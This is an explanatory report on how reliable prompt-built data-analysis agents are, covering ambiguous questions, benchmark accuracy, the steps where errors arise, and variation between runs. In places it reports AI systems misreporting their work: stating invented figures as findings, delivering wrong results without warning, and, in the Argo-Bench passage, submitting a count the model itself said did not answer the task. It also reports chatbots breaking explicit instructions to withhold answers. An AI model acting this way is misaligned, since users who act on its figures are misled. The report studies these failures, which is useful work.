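# How reliable are data-analysis agents that people build by prompting? Wording effects, invented figures and ways to check

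## What do people build when they build an analytical agent by prompting?

An analytical agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions about data in several steps. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, piece by piece, choosing each piece by estimated probability. ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, run on such models. With instructions and a few tools, a model can open a spreadsheet, run calculations on it and write up the result.

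Building an analytical agent used to require a programmer. Several companies now sell products that create a working agent from a description of the job in ordinary language. Some users of these products are end-user builders, people who make an agent for their own work and have no training in programming or statistics. They then act on the agent's figures. Whether they can do so safely depends on how often the figures are right, how much they vary between attempts or wordings, whether the agent ever invents them, and what a non-statistician can check.

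### The parts of an agent and the people who assemble them

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for one purpose. According to OpenAI, it answers from its instructions, knowledge and enabled capabilities. Most competing products ask the builder for much the same things. The instructions, which developers call a "system prompt", are text that the builder writes once and the agent receives with every question, such as "You are our sales analyst. Answer briefly and give percentages." The builder can also upload up to 20 files as knowledge, which OpenAI describes as source material rather than rules for behaviour.

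The capabilities are tools, and they matter most for data. A language model alone can only produce text. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a file reader, a database or a web search, that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software runs the program and gives the model its output, called the tool return. In code execution, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the software runs it and returns whatever it printed. This lets an agent add up ten thousand rows exactly.

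Code execution is often optional. In Microsoft's Agent Builder it is a switch labelled "Create documents, charts, and code". Taylor, in a May 2026 guide for staff and students at a Colorado university, lists the same option for custom GPTs and tells builders to enable only the capabilities that their GPT needs. That is sensible, but builders then need to know that a question about growth rates requires code, because the agent will answer without it. Microsoft's training text *Create and configure declarative agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that a newly created agent has no access to company documents or tools, so its responses come from what the model already contains.

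Microsoft's *Create an agent in Copilot Chat* describes Agent Builder as a tool for business users with no programming experience. Microsoft recommends that builders describe the agent in conversation while Copilot fills in its name, description and instructions. A language model may therefore have drafted the standing instructions, and the builder may only have skimmed them. Microsoft's *6 core capabilities to scale agent adoption in 2026* gives the example of a sales operations manager who publishes an agent that watches for changes in pending deals and flags those at risk. In a Microsoft training exercise, learners build an agent with code execution and have it analyse sales data and draw charts.

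Many agents that employees build are simpler than this. Microsoft's *How our employees are extending enterprise AI with custom retrieval agents* describes a "retrieval agent" as Copilot plus its creator's instructions plus a particular data set. Such an agent finds and summarises passages, which is different from calculating. If a user asks for a total that no document contains, and nobody has switched on code execution, the model has to generate the number as text.

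OpenAI no longer lets people create new custom GPTs on personal accounts, even paid ones, so someone building one now typically has an account through an employer or university. People can also use coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, in which a language model writes and runs code for them. They can ask a coding agent questions about their data directly, or have it write a lasting program such as a dashboard. The choice affects reliability because a finished dashboard runs the same code every month, while an agent may write new code for every question. With ready-made analysis agents, the vendor has done most of the configuring and the customer mainly asks questions. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) lists Julius and Databricks' Genie Code among many others, and *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) describes one from the company Fabi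 that connects to an organisation's databases and takes questions through Slack.

It is hard to tell how many people build analytical agents by prompting, because the counts come from companies that sell the tools. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) says that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365 grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026. An agent counts as active if someone used it on at least one day in a 28-day window, or if it completed one run on its own. Microsoft does not give the starting number or separate agents that analyse data from other agents, such as those that answer questions about holiday policy.

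*34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, a promotional article by the automation company Zapier that KRDO reprinted, reports a survey of 818 US workers who had built something for work with AI coding tools. About a third had no formal programming background. Of that third, 41% had built data analysis or visualisation tools, the most common category, and 30% went from idea to working tool in under a day. The survey excluded people who had not built anything, so it doesn't measure how common such building is. Zapier also sells the kind of integration that the article recommends.

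### One question, from the manager to the report

Suppose a manager has built an agent for regional sales and attached a spreadsheet with a row for each region and month. She asks, "Which region has grown most?"

The software joins her question to the standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model as one text. The model produces a short plan and a first request, such as to open the spreadsheet and show the top few rows. The software carries out the request and appends the tool return, here the column names and some sample values, to the text. The model continues from this longer text by writing a Python program that adds up sales by region and year. The software runs the program and returns the totals, in which sales rose from 100 to 130 in North and from 400 to 460 in South. If the program had crashed, the software would have returned the error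 message instead, and the model would probably have written a corrected program. This repeats until the model gives a final answer and makes no further request. One complete pass from question to report is called a run.

*DA-Studio* (2026) describes a working research system that follows the same sequence. The user states a task and uploads files, and the system runs the generated code in a sandbox, a workspace closed off from the rest of the computer. It then feeds the results into the next step and shows the user every step. Not every product shows the steps so readily, and seeing them matters a good deal to the manager because of how numbers get into the report.

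The model writes the report as it writes any text, one piece at a time according to estimated probabilities. If the report contains "North grew by 30%", the model may have copied the figure from the Python program's output. It may also have worked the figure out in its own text from the 100 and the 130, which is easy here but riskier with longer sums. Or it may have calculated nothing and written "30%" because that is a likely continuation of a sentence about regional growth. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting written for users, describes language models as composing their answers from patterns learned in training. That process works just as smoothly when the data are absent. The three cases look identical in the report, and only the record of the steps shows which one occurred.

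Wrong numbers are therefore either invented or miscalculated. An invented figure is stated as a finding, but neither the data nor any calculation supports it. If the spreadsheet failed to open and the report still gives North's growth as 12%, the 12% is invented. A miscalculated figure comes from the data, but with the wrong rows, definition or method. If the program counted every March sale twice, the resulting growth rate is miscalculated. Someone can catch an invented figure by checking whether a calculation exists, but catching a miscalculated one requires reading or redoing the calculation and judging whether it was the right one. That is much harder for a person who cannot read Python.

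### What "grown most" leaves open

Some answers mislead although every number in them is correct. The manager's question has two good answers:

| Region | First year | Second year | Growth in amount | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 130 | 30 | 30% |
| South | 400 | 460 | 60 | 15% |

South has grown most in amount and North in rate. The manager's question does not specify which she meant, and if the report names one region without giving the measure, she has no hint that there was another answer. Her prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a choice that the result depends on.

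The measure is only one such choice. She named no period, so the agent could compare the last two years, the last two quarters, or the first and last months in the file. She also didn't mention refunds. Suppose customers in South returned goods worth 35 in the second year, with no refunds elsewhere, and the spreadsheet keeps refunds in a separate column. Net of refunds, South rose only from 400 to 425, and North leads on both measures. Or suppose the file lacks North's last two months. If sales run evenly through the year, North's total drops from 130 to about 108, its growth falls to 8%, and South leads on both measures. Neither the question nor the standing instructions include a request to look for missing months, and a program that sums a column runs without an error when rows are missing.

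Whether the agent-builder's instructions cover a choice determines whether the agent can get it wrong. If the company always reports sales net of refunds and the standing instructions say so, a growth rate that ignores refunds is a miscalculation. If nobody wrote the rule down, the agent has picked one of two reasonable readings. But a ten-month total presented as a full year's is wrong under any reading.

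*ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a collection of 25,105 questions about tables, sorts such gaps by the part of a database query they affect: the column to report, the table to read, or the condition that picks out the rows. In the sales example, refunds are a column problem and the period is a row problem. Close to half of the questions have more than one type of gap. The researchers generated the gaps on purpose and set their proportions, so the counts do not measure how often real users leave things out.

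Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, found similar ambiguity in 15 datasets commonly used to test systems that answer questions about tables. They used a language model to classify the questions and checked its labels against experts' labels. Only a small fraction of the questions had a single possible reading, and the fraction was particularly low in datasets with complex analyses. Many questions specified the procedure but not the data to apply it to. This ambiguity makes accuracy hard to measure, because a test with one official answer will mark a different but reasonable reading as an error.

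Gomm and his co-authors regard some of this vagueness as acceptable. People leave things out in conversation because they expect the listener to fill them in, and "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" is a good question even though it does not define summer. "What is the average temperature?" is different because it gives no hint of the place. On this view, the manager's question is like the one about Copenhagen. It has a few sensible readings, and a good system should choose one and disclose the choice. The argument is convincing up to a point, but it depends heavily on the disclosure. If the report gives only "South", the manager cannot correct a choice she does not know about.

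Models often meet requirements that the user left out of the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied prompts in general, not only prompts for data analysis, and found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default. However, underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed, sometimes with a drop in accuracy of more than 20%. This is a problem for end users who build agents, since the vendor may replace the model behind the product, and an agent that had always reported rates might start to report amounts. Yang and colleagues also found that adding all the requirements to the prompt did not consistently help, because models can follow only a limited number of instructions well and the requirements can conflict with one another.

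### How non-experts write and test their instructions

OpenAI advises builders to check that a GPT works before sharing it, and Microsoft tells them to describe the agent, test it and refine its instructions. Research on what people do in practice is less reassuring.

In the best-known early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), ten people tried to build a tutorial chatbot using only plain-language instructions on GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience, according to an interview with co-author Qian Yang in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. The participants tried things as they occurred to them and struggled to make systematic progress. They wrote instructions as if to another person, staying polite and avoiding repetition even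 after hearing that repetition helped. Advice about repetition may well be out of date for current models. Yang's warning about brittle prompts, which work for some inputs and fail for others, remains more relevant, because a builder who tries only a few inputs will not see the failures.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows people without programming or statistical training through the whole process of writing instructions for an agent that analyses their own data, testing it, and relying on its figures. Several studies cover part of this. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied 31 novices using the commercial agents Operator and Manus, but they did not build any agents. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) includes interviews with six people who had never programmed before they built or modified an agent, but their agents were companions, most of them romantic.

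In the closest study, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues ran an online course in which 87 educators in higher education built 214 chatbots on Playlab, a no-code platform. The researchers had every chatbot's standing instructions and the transcript of every conversation, more than 17,000 messages in all. Most of the chatbots were tutors and writing helpers. Of the 187 sets of instructions that the educators had edited, about one in 200 called for analytics or prediction, so the results apply to data analysis only by analogy.

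The educators specified what the chatbot should do more often than what it should not do. Every edited set of instructions named at least one task. About 57% set a limit on accuracy or scope, but fewer than 10% addressed the possibility that the model would make things up. Someone building an analytical agent would presumably want that instruction first. The educators also relied heavily on the template that came with the course. Most filled in its slots for role, context and workflow, and 96% of the prompts without an original style instruction kept the template's stock line.

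The educators did little testing. They tested, revised and retested 14% of the chatbots, and ran no substantive test on 19%. The median educator held three test conversations. Of the chatbots that were tested, 61% had all their tests within a single day. These educators had just taken a course with a unit on evaluating AI output, so untrained builders may well test less.

Across the 36 chatbots that reached real users, the number of test conversations had essentially no correlation with the later failure rate (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Thirty-six cases are weak evidence, and builders of difficult chatbots may have tested more because they ran into more trouble. Xiao and colleagues' explanation is that the builders, who were educators, tested the wrong things. The educators' trials had covered 91% of the ordinary uses that came up after release, but only 26% of the uses that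 worked against the chatbot's purpose, such as students trying to get the answer to an exercise. Of the failures in which a chatbot gave an answer it should have withheld, 92% came from chatbots explicitly instructed not to. That share is probably high partly because the study judged responses against what the instructions described, but these chatbots still broke an explicit instruction.

For the manager with the sales agent, the equivalent of a student fishing for answers is probably an awkward file, such as a spreadsheet missing North's last two months. She would naturally test the agent on last year's spreadsheet, which she knows is complete, with the question she already has in mind, and get a sensible answer. The incomplete spreadsheet would turn up later, after she had stopped testing.

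## How accurate are the agents when the data are complete and the tools work?

Even with last year's complete spreadsheet, a file that opens and code that runs, the manager's agent can get the figure wrong. Scores in published tests range from above 90% to below 40%. Much of the difference comes from whether the agent calculates at all and how many choices the analysis leaves to it.

### Calculating a total or estimating it

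An agent that runs code to total a column will add correctly, although its program may use the wrong column or skip rows. Without code, the model generates the total as text. For a column of several thousand amounts, it gives a plausible number, and it may not have received all the rows, because products limit how much text goes into one request.

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a study from the US research organisation Mathematica, compared agents with and without code on 35 questions with validated answers. The questions were about the American Community Survey, a large US survey whose public files hold individual records. Some asked for population estimates, and others for the effect of one thing on another. The population estimates are harder than they look because each record has a weight, the number of people that respondent represents. Suppose one respondent has a degree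 and a weight of 80, and another has no degree and a weight of 120. An agent that counts rows will report that 50% of the population has a degree, but the correct estimate is 40%.

Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) found that models with code execution scored between 75% and 92% on descriptive questions. The models differed more on causal questions. ChatGPT 5.1 got all of the causal questions right, though not every population estimate. They give no percentage for the models without code execution, but describe the error rates as substantial, with errors often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

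The models without code also had no access to the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code. Mathematica used that condition mainly to check whether the models had memorised the survey's results. The condition resembles an agent whose builder attached no file and left code execution off. It doesn't measure how well a model adds up a table it has received.

*Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) built around a fictional company's records, compares a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in two agent programs, one with code execution and one without. On questions that require computation, the model gave 24 correct answers with code execution and 8 without. The programs differed in other ways too, so code execution may not explain the whole difference. An agent also has to find the right information to calculate from, and code execution made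 no such difference there. On eight questions about knowledge hidden in the company's records, 12 of 24 runs were correct with it and 13 without.

### Scores once the code runs

For *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 sets of questions about public government data, with tables averaging 210,000 rows. They ran several models inside an agent program that described each column, ran the model's code and retried when something looked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got every question right in 39% of the sets, and GPT-5.1 did so in 35%. The three models answered between 49% and 53% of the individual questions correctly. These figures probably understate accuracy somewhat, because the researchers dropped the questions on which four models agreed and required text answers to match the reference exactly.

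When an agent gets an answer wrong, it usually gives no sign of it. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), an existing agent, DS-STAR, attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It delivered a wrong result without warning in 405 of them (38%) and no result in only 84. DS-STAR already checks its own work repeatedly. The researchers' own agent, which adds further checks while the code runs, still delivered 289 wrong results without warning.

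Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, a data-analysis software company, point out in the abstract for a conference talk that a model writing software can often test whether the program works and use the result to improve it. In data analysis, it is often less clear whether the answer is right. If the manager's agent reports 15% growth instead of 30%, no test will catch the error.

### One hospital analysis, stage by stage

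Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital studied where in an analysis such errors arise. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease, so that they could compare its figures with the published analysis. They used three versions of the product: Chat, a conversation; Code, which runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which works most independently. One prompt asked the agent for research questions, another asked it to plan and carry out an analysis, and a third asked it to carry out a plan that the researchers supplied. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs.

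The early stages went well. On a five-point scale, the 18 proposed questions averaged 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. The agent named the right statistical methods in all nine of its plans. Of the 18 runs that involved calculation, 17 finished, and their simplest estimates were almost identical. For example, the estimated median time to reach good eyesight was 2.03 or 2.04 years in all 17.

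Errors appeared when the agent turned a plan into code. Working from its own plan, it analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 in every Chat and Code run and in one of the three Cowork runs. The program dropped 184 eyes because it applied a cut-off too strictly, as happens when "at least" becomes "more than". It did not crash, and independent runs produced the same wrong count, so a user who repeated the run as a check would have gained confidence in that count.

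The best plans did not lead to the best code. One of the two strongest plans treated eyesight as a continuous measurement, but its script split eyesight into categories and crashed. The other left the number of injections out of the formula, but its script included it, which changed the main result, a hazard ratio, from 1.434 to 1.329. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in different groups. Here 1.434 means that for every five additional letters a patient could read on the eye chart at the start, the rate of reaching good eyesight was about 43% higher. The attempt with the vaguest plan got the number of eyes right. Nine plans are too few to rule out any link between plan and code, but they show that a good plan can precede bad code. This is a problem for end-user builders, who can read the plan but may not be able to read the code.

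With a detailed plan from the researchers, seven of the eight runs that finished now had the right number of eyes. But every run that used the plan's data layout put the injection count back in the formula, even though the plan excluded it and explained why. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in several of these runs and barely changed in others.

Nearly every summary copied its numbers correctly from the record of the run, so the wrong figures were miscalculated and hardly ever invented. One summary omitted that the original script had crashed and that its numbers came from a corrected one. The longer narrative summaries were weaker. Of the 17, 8 were fully satisfactory, 7 had a minor problem and 2 had serious errors. One of those two claimed that a drug was superior on an outcome for which the published study had found no difference. In the other, faulty code had reversed the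 direction of an effect, and the text presented the reversal as a paradox and explained it.

The study tested one model on one data set, which people had already cleaned. It also judged the agent against a published analysis that violated an assumption of its own method and did not account for some eyes belonging to the same patient. None of the agent's original runs tested the assumption. When the researchers later asked explicitly for such checks, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs, so it was able to do them but the original prompt had not asked for them.

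### The steps at which figures go wrong

A miscalculated figure can arise at any step between the question and the conclusion, and the manager's spreadsheet offers an example of each.

| Step | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The program measures something other than what the user asked for | Growth in the number of orders instead of sales |
| Table | It reads the wrong file, sheet or column | The sheet of sales targets |
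| Rows | It leaves rows out or includes too many | Adding an "all regions" row to the regional rows |
| Joins | It combines two tables in a way that repeats or loses rows | Counting an order twice because it went out in two parcels |
| Formula | It uses the right data in the wrong calculation | Averaging monthly growth rates instead of comparing yearly totals |
| Inference | The calculation is right but does not support the conclusion | Announcing a trend because of one exceptional month |

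Joins are probably the least familiar of these to someone who has only used a single spreadsheet. Suppose North has two orders, worth 60 and 40, and the first went out in two parcels. Joining the table of orders to the table of parcels produces three rows, worth 60, 60 and 40, because the first order appears once for each parcel. The rows add up to 160, although North sold only 100. The program runs normally, and 160 looks plausible.

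Researchers divide errors among the steps of an analysis in different ways. *OGDA* (2026) groups faulty joins, filters and statistical methods as errors in the design of the analysis, and keeps misread questions, wrong inputs and faulty data cleaning separate. It also sets aside answers that lost marks only because of their format or a fault in the answer key, because these lower a benchmark score without being errors in the analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has a category for misunderstandings of what a measure, field or population means, and its instructions stress that these can occur even when the code runs.

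The only detailed count of errors here is for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hasegawa and colleagues sorted its wrong answers and found that 32.4% came from missing or wrong row filters. In a typical case, a population table had rows for men, women and the total, so adding up all three counted everyone twice. The question included no warning about this. Another 23.2% came from mistakes in preparing the data, such as reading a date in the wrong order or leaving "1,234,567" as text. Only 4.3% came from choosing the wrong table.

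When Hasegawa and colleagues showed Gemini as many as 200 sample rows of the raw table instead of 10, its score fell from 31% to 28%. A compact summary of each column's contents raised it to 36%. The summary lists the categories in a column, so the model has less need to guess them. Describing the columns would probably not have prevented either error in the hospital study, because the lost eyes came from a problem with rows and the injection count from a problem with the formula.

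### When the calculation is right and the conclusion is wrong

Errors of inference are the hardest to see because every number may be correct. They often involve a p-value, which is the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data if there were no relationship. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that a relationship exists. Many tests produce p-values, and they suit different kinds of data.

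Suppose the manager asks whether advertising goes with growth, and her spreadsheet covers eight shops:

| Shop | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising (thousands) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 40 |
| Sales growth (%) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 30 |

Among shops A to G, the correlation between advertising and growth is exactly zero. Shop H is far above the others on both measures. Across all eight shops, the ordinary linear correlation is 0.97, with a p-value of about 0.0001, which looks like very strong evidence of a link. A rank-based test uses only each shop's position in the order, so H counts as the largest rather than as several times larger than the rest. The correlation then drops to 0.33 and the p-value rises to about 0.4. An agent that runs the first test and reports a strong link has done the arithmetic correctly, but its claim about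 all eight shops depends on shop H alone.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same error in GPT-5.4. The task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is correlated with the tumour's purity, and a few extreme cases produced the apparent link. GPT-5.4 identified these cases in its output but still used linear regression. The wrong test can also hide a difference. In a simulated comparison of two servers' response times, a rank-based test gives a p-value of 0.018, while a common test of averages gives 0.07 and misses the difference.

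The tumour question is an example of the kind of problem in P-Bench, the researchers' set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a question and a data set, chooses a test, runs it and reports a p-value and a conclusion. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion in 92.9% of the easy tasks but only 58.3% of the hard ones, where the method needs more care or the researchers had deliberately altered the data. There are only two possible conclusions, so 58.3% may not be much better than guessing. When the p-value also had to be close to the reference, the scores fell to 64.7% and 30.5%, so GPT-5.4 often reached the right conclusion with an inaccurate p-value.

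Some of these errors are debatable, because P-Bench compares each answer with a single reference analysis, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several tests may be defensible for the same question. Still, the failures they examined look like failures of judgement. They reviewed 213 failures by the smaller version of Fisher-R1, a small open model they had trained on simulated tasks with known answers. Of these, 78 came from a badly specified analysis and 65 from mishandled problems in the data. They found no case where every earlier step was right and only the p-value was wrong.

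With training, the larger version of Fisher-R1 reached the right conclusion in 65.8% of the hard tasks, up from 51.5% for the model it started from. It also beat GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, but not on the easy ones. People who build agents by prompting cannot retrain a model, but the result suggests that the weakness is not permanent.

### What the models of mid-2026 and later do better

Scores on some older benchmarks suggest that the problem is almost solved, but such scores are hard to interpret when the answer key contains errors. On Spider 2.0-Snow, which tests whether a system can turn questions into database queries, the best score has risen from 23.8% at release to 96.7%. However, *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow's published reference queries.

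*SleuthBench* (2026) found more mixed results. It tested six models with Python, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On questions about data quality, the models scored between 78% and 87%. On questions about how much particular columns contribute to a result, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%, Claude Fable 5 scored 45% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 19%. A builder who tested only questions about data quality would see little reason to prefer one model to another.

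Argo-Bench shows the clearest improvement between model versions. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work at the data-analysis vendor TextQL, simulated a food delivery company with 235 linked tables, so they know the true answers. They kept the tables free of contradictions. In September 2026 they ran 14 models once on each of 210 tasks. The average score out of 100 rose from 17.3 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 51.8 for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 36.8 for GPT-6 Sol to 49.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 59.5, and averaged 90 on the finance tasks.

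Even so, Opus 5.5 fully solved only 34.8% of the tasks. Many failing runs applied sound methods to the wrong quantity. One task was to count the location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app sends them every half hour while a courier is idle, but the company's tables keep only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got every month wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway.

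Another task depended on who was a member when the company sent out a discount. Members whose card is declined keep their benefits for seven days, but their contracts stay on file for weeks. In 24 failing runs, the agent used the contract dates to determine membership, and in seven of those every other figure was right to within a few dollars. In the three successful runs, the agent worked out membership from the billing history and compared the result with the orders on which members had received a benefit.

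Inference also remains weak. The models had to give ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time, but across 4,553 forecasts the ranges contained it only 44.8% of the time.

These tasks are much harder than the manager's question, and Tomitsuka and colleagues warn that the scores do not estimate performance on a real company's data. A current model with code execution should add up the figures for her two regions correctly almost every time. But the membership problem can also arise in a small spreadsheet. If a column called "sales" includes orders that customers later cancelled, the agent can detect this only if another column shows it or the builder has written it down.

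## Does the same prompt give the same result twice?

The manager can ask her agent the same question about the same file twice and get North the first time and South the second. This can happen without any malfunction because of how a language model produces text. In an analysis with many steps, a small early difference can grow larger.

### Why identical runs differ

The software picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities the model estimates. Suppose an agent is writing code to add up a column, and the model gives a 60% probability to the column name "sales" and 40% to "net_sales", which is sales minus refunds. On average, four runs in ten will then report a different quantity from the other six.

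A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely piece. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the odds stay at 60 to 40. At 0.5 they become 69 to 31, and at 0.3 they become 79 to 21. At zero the software always takes the most likely piece, so in theory every run produces the same text.

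In practice it doesn't. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy on a set of college mathematics questions varied over 20 identical runs, even with temperature zero, a fixed random seed (the number that starts the random draws) and the same hardware.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. The answer one user gets therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Only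 the provider can prevent this, by fixing the order of the additions.

These differences are tiny and matter only where two pieces of text are almost equally likely, so *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats temperature zero as close enough to deterministic. It also warns that accuracy can vary by a few points between runs, especially in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Data analysis is probably closer to long reasoning, because once a run has picked a different column, every later step builds on it. If an analysis involves ten independent choices and each goes the usual way 95% of the time, only about 60% of runs will make all ten the usual way.

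The user may not be able to change the temperature anyway. GPT-5 doesn't allow it, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In the paper's tests, GPT-5 ran three times on the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. The manager has only one question, so a stable average over many questions doesn't guarantee that the manager will get the same answer twice.

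### 480 attempts at one analysis

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested how this affects a realistic analysis. They used 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024, with missing values and inconsistent names. The models had to work out how often each organisation reappointed people, and whether that rate was related to the number of appointments it made. The instructions resembled a manager's brief to a junior analyst, so they left some details open.

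Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received the task in two forms. In one form, a single prompt contained all five steps and the model wrote one program. In the other, each step had its own prompt and its own program. With four temperature settings and ten runs of every combination, this came to 480 attempts. (GPT-5-mini accepts only its default temperature of 1, so all 80 of its attempts used that.)

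| Step | Task | Where the runs differed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine the twelve yearly files | Some programs left out files or read the years differently |
| 2 | Mark a record as a reappointment if the same person had already held the same position in the same organisation | Different sorting and tie-breaking changed which record counted as the first |
| 3 | Count appointments and reappointments for each organisation and year | Some programs kept records with no organisation and others dropped them |
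| 4 | Fit a straight line relating the reappointment rate to the number of appointments | The line depended on the records that earlier steps had kept |
| 5 | Draw a chart with the line on it | Cui and Alexander checked only that a chart existed |

The second step can change the yearly rates, though it looks harmless. Suppose someone joined a health board in 2014 and again in 2018. If the program sorts by year, it marks the 2018 record as the reappointment. If it puts 2018 first, it marks the 2014 record instead, which changes the rates for both years but not the total. When two records tie on every field the program sorts by, their order depends on the sorting method, which hardly anyone would think to specify.

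Missing values have a similar effect. About 56 records, or 1.5%, had no organisation. A program that keeps them creates an extra, nameless organisation, which adds as many as 12 points to the roughly 200 that determine the line. The models' output matched the human analysis least often at steps 2 and 3. Where a model's reappointment rate differed from the human one, it was nearly always lower.

The final results fell into clusters because each open choice has only a few options. Two choices with two options each allow at most four versions of the prepared data, and each version produces one slope (the change in the reappointment rate for each additional appointment). The slopes differed across runs in both size and sign.

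Most of the time this didn't change the conclusion. Analysts judge a slope by its t-statistic, the slope divided by its standard error (a measure of the slope's uncertainty), and usually treat a value above 2 or below -2 as evidence of a relationship. In most runs the t-statistic was near zero, as in the human analysis, and a slope that weak can switch from slightly positive to slightly negative without meaning anything. But a few single-prompt settings produced values large enough for a user to report a significant relationship. Setting the temperature to zero didn't guarantee that runs would agree. A person who ran the analysis once and got an unusual result would have had little warning, since the output almost always had the right columns and values in a valid range.

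Cui and Alexander also found that splitting the task into separate prompts tended to lower the share of runs that finished. An error in one program stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every single-prompt run and none of the split ones, because each attempt failed at step 2 over the location of a file. This is weak evidence that an agent needs the whole task at once, because the models wrote their programs without seeing error messages, whereas an agent sees them and can try again.

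The evidence of variation has the same limitation, because it comes from one data set and from programs that nobody revised. The human analysis isn't the only defensible one, and Cui and Alexander describe the other results as different rather than wrong.

### Variation in working agents

Agents that can run and correct their own code also give varying results. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one US investment fund. For the hypothesis about growth in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. If people keep trading 100 shares a day while the price doubles, the dollar volume doubles but the share volume stays the same. Among agents that used the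 same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points.

Like "grown most" in the manager's question, "volume" was ambiguous, and its interpretation varied between runs. One sentence defining the term in the standing instructions would have removed nearly all of the disagreement about volume. A single clarification would have helped less with one measure of trading costs, where the most influential choice explained only 14% of the variation.

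Gao and Xiao used two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each tended to use the same measures from run to run. Much of the disagreement was therefore between the models, so someone who reruns only one of them will see less of it. Agreement between runs also does not prove that a result is right, as the miscounted eyes in the hospital study showed.

Different methods can still lead to similar findings. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with 20 human research teams. Its title describes the agents as "Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent".

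Results were less reassuring on a task with one correct answer. In *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain in which some producers delivered poor goods. The data had no column for quality, so the agent had to trace falling sales back through stores and a wholesaler, then name the combinations of supplier and product at fault. Its score was the number of combinations it got right divided by the number that appeared in its answer, the true list or both. For example, an agent that finds three of four faulty combinations and wrongly names one other scores three out of five, or 0.6.

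The researchers ran eight models, most at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 15 configurations. Each configuration ran five times under each of four conditions. The researchers measured unsteadiness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the five scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) divided by the average. Five scores of 0.5 give a coefficient of 0, while scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 have the same average but give a coefficient of 0.89.

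| Model and reasoning effort | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, extra high | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 0.70 |
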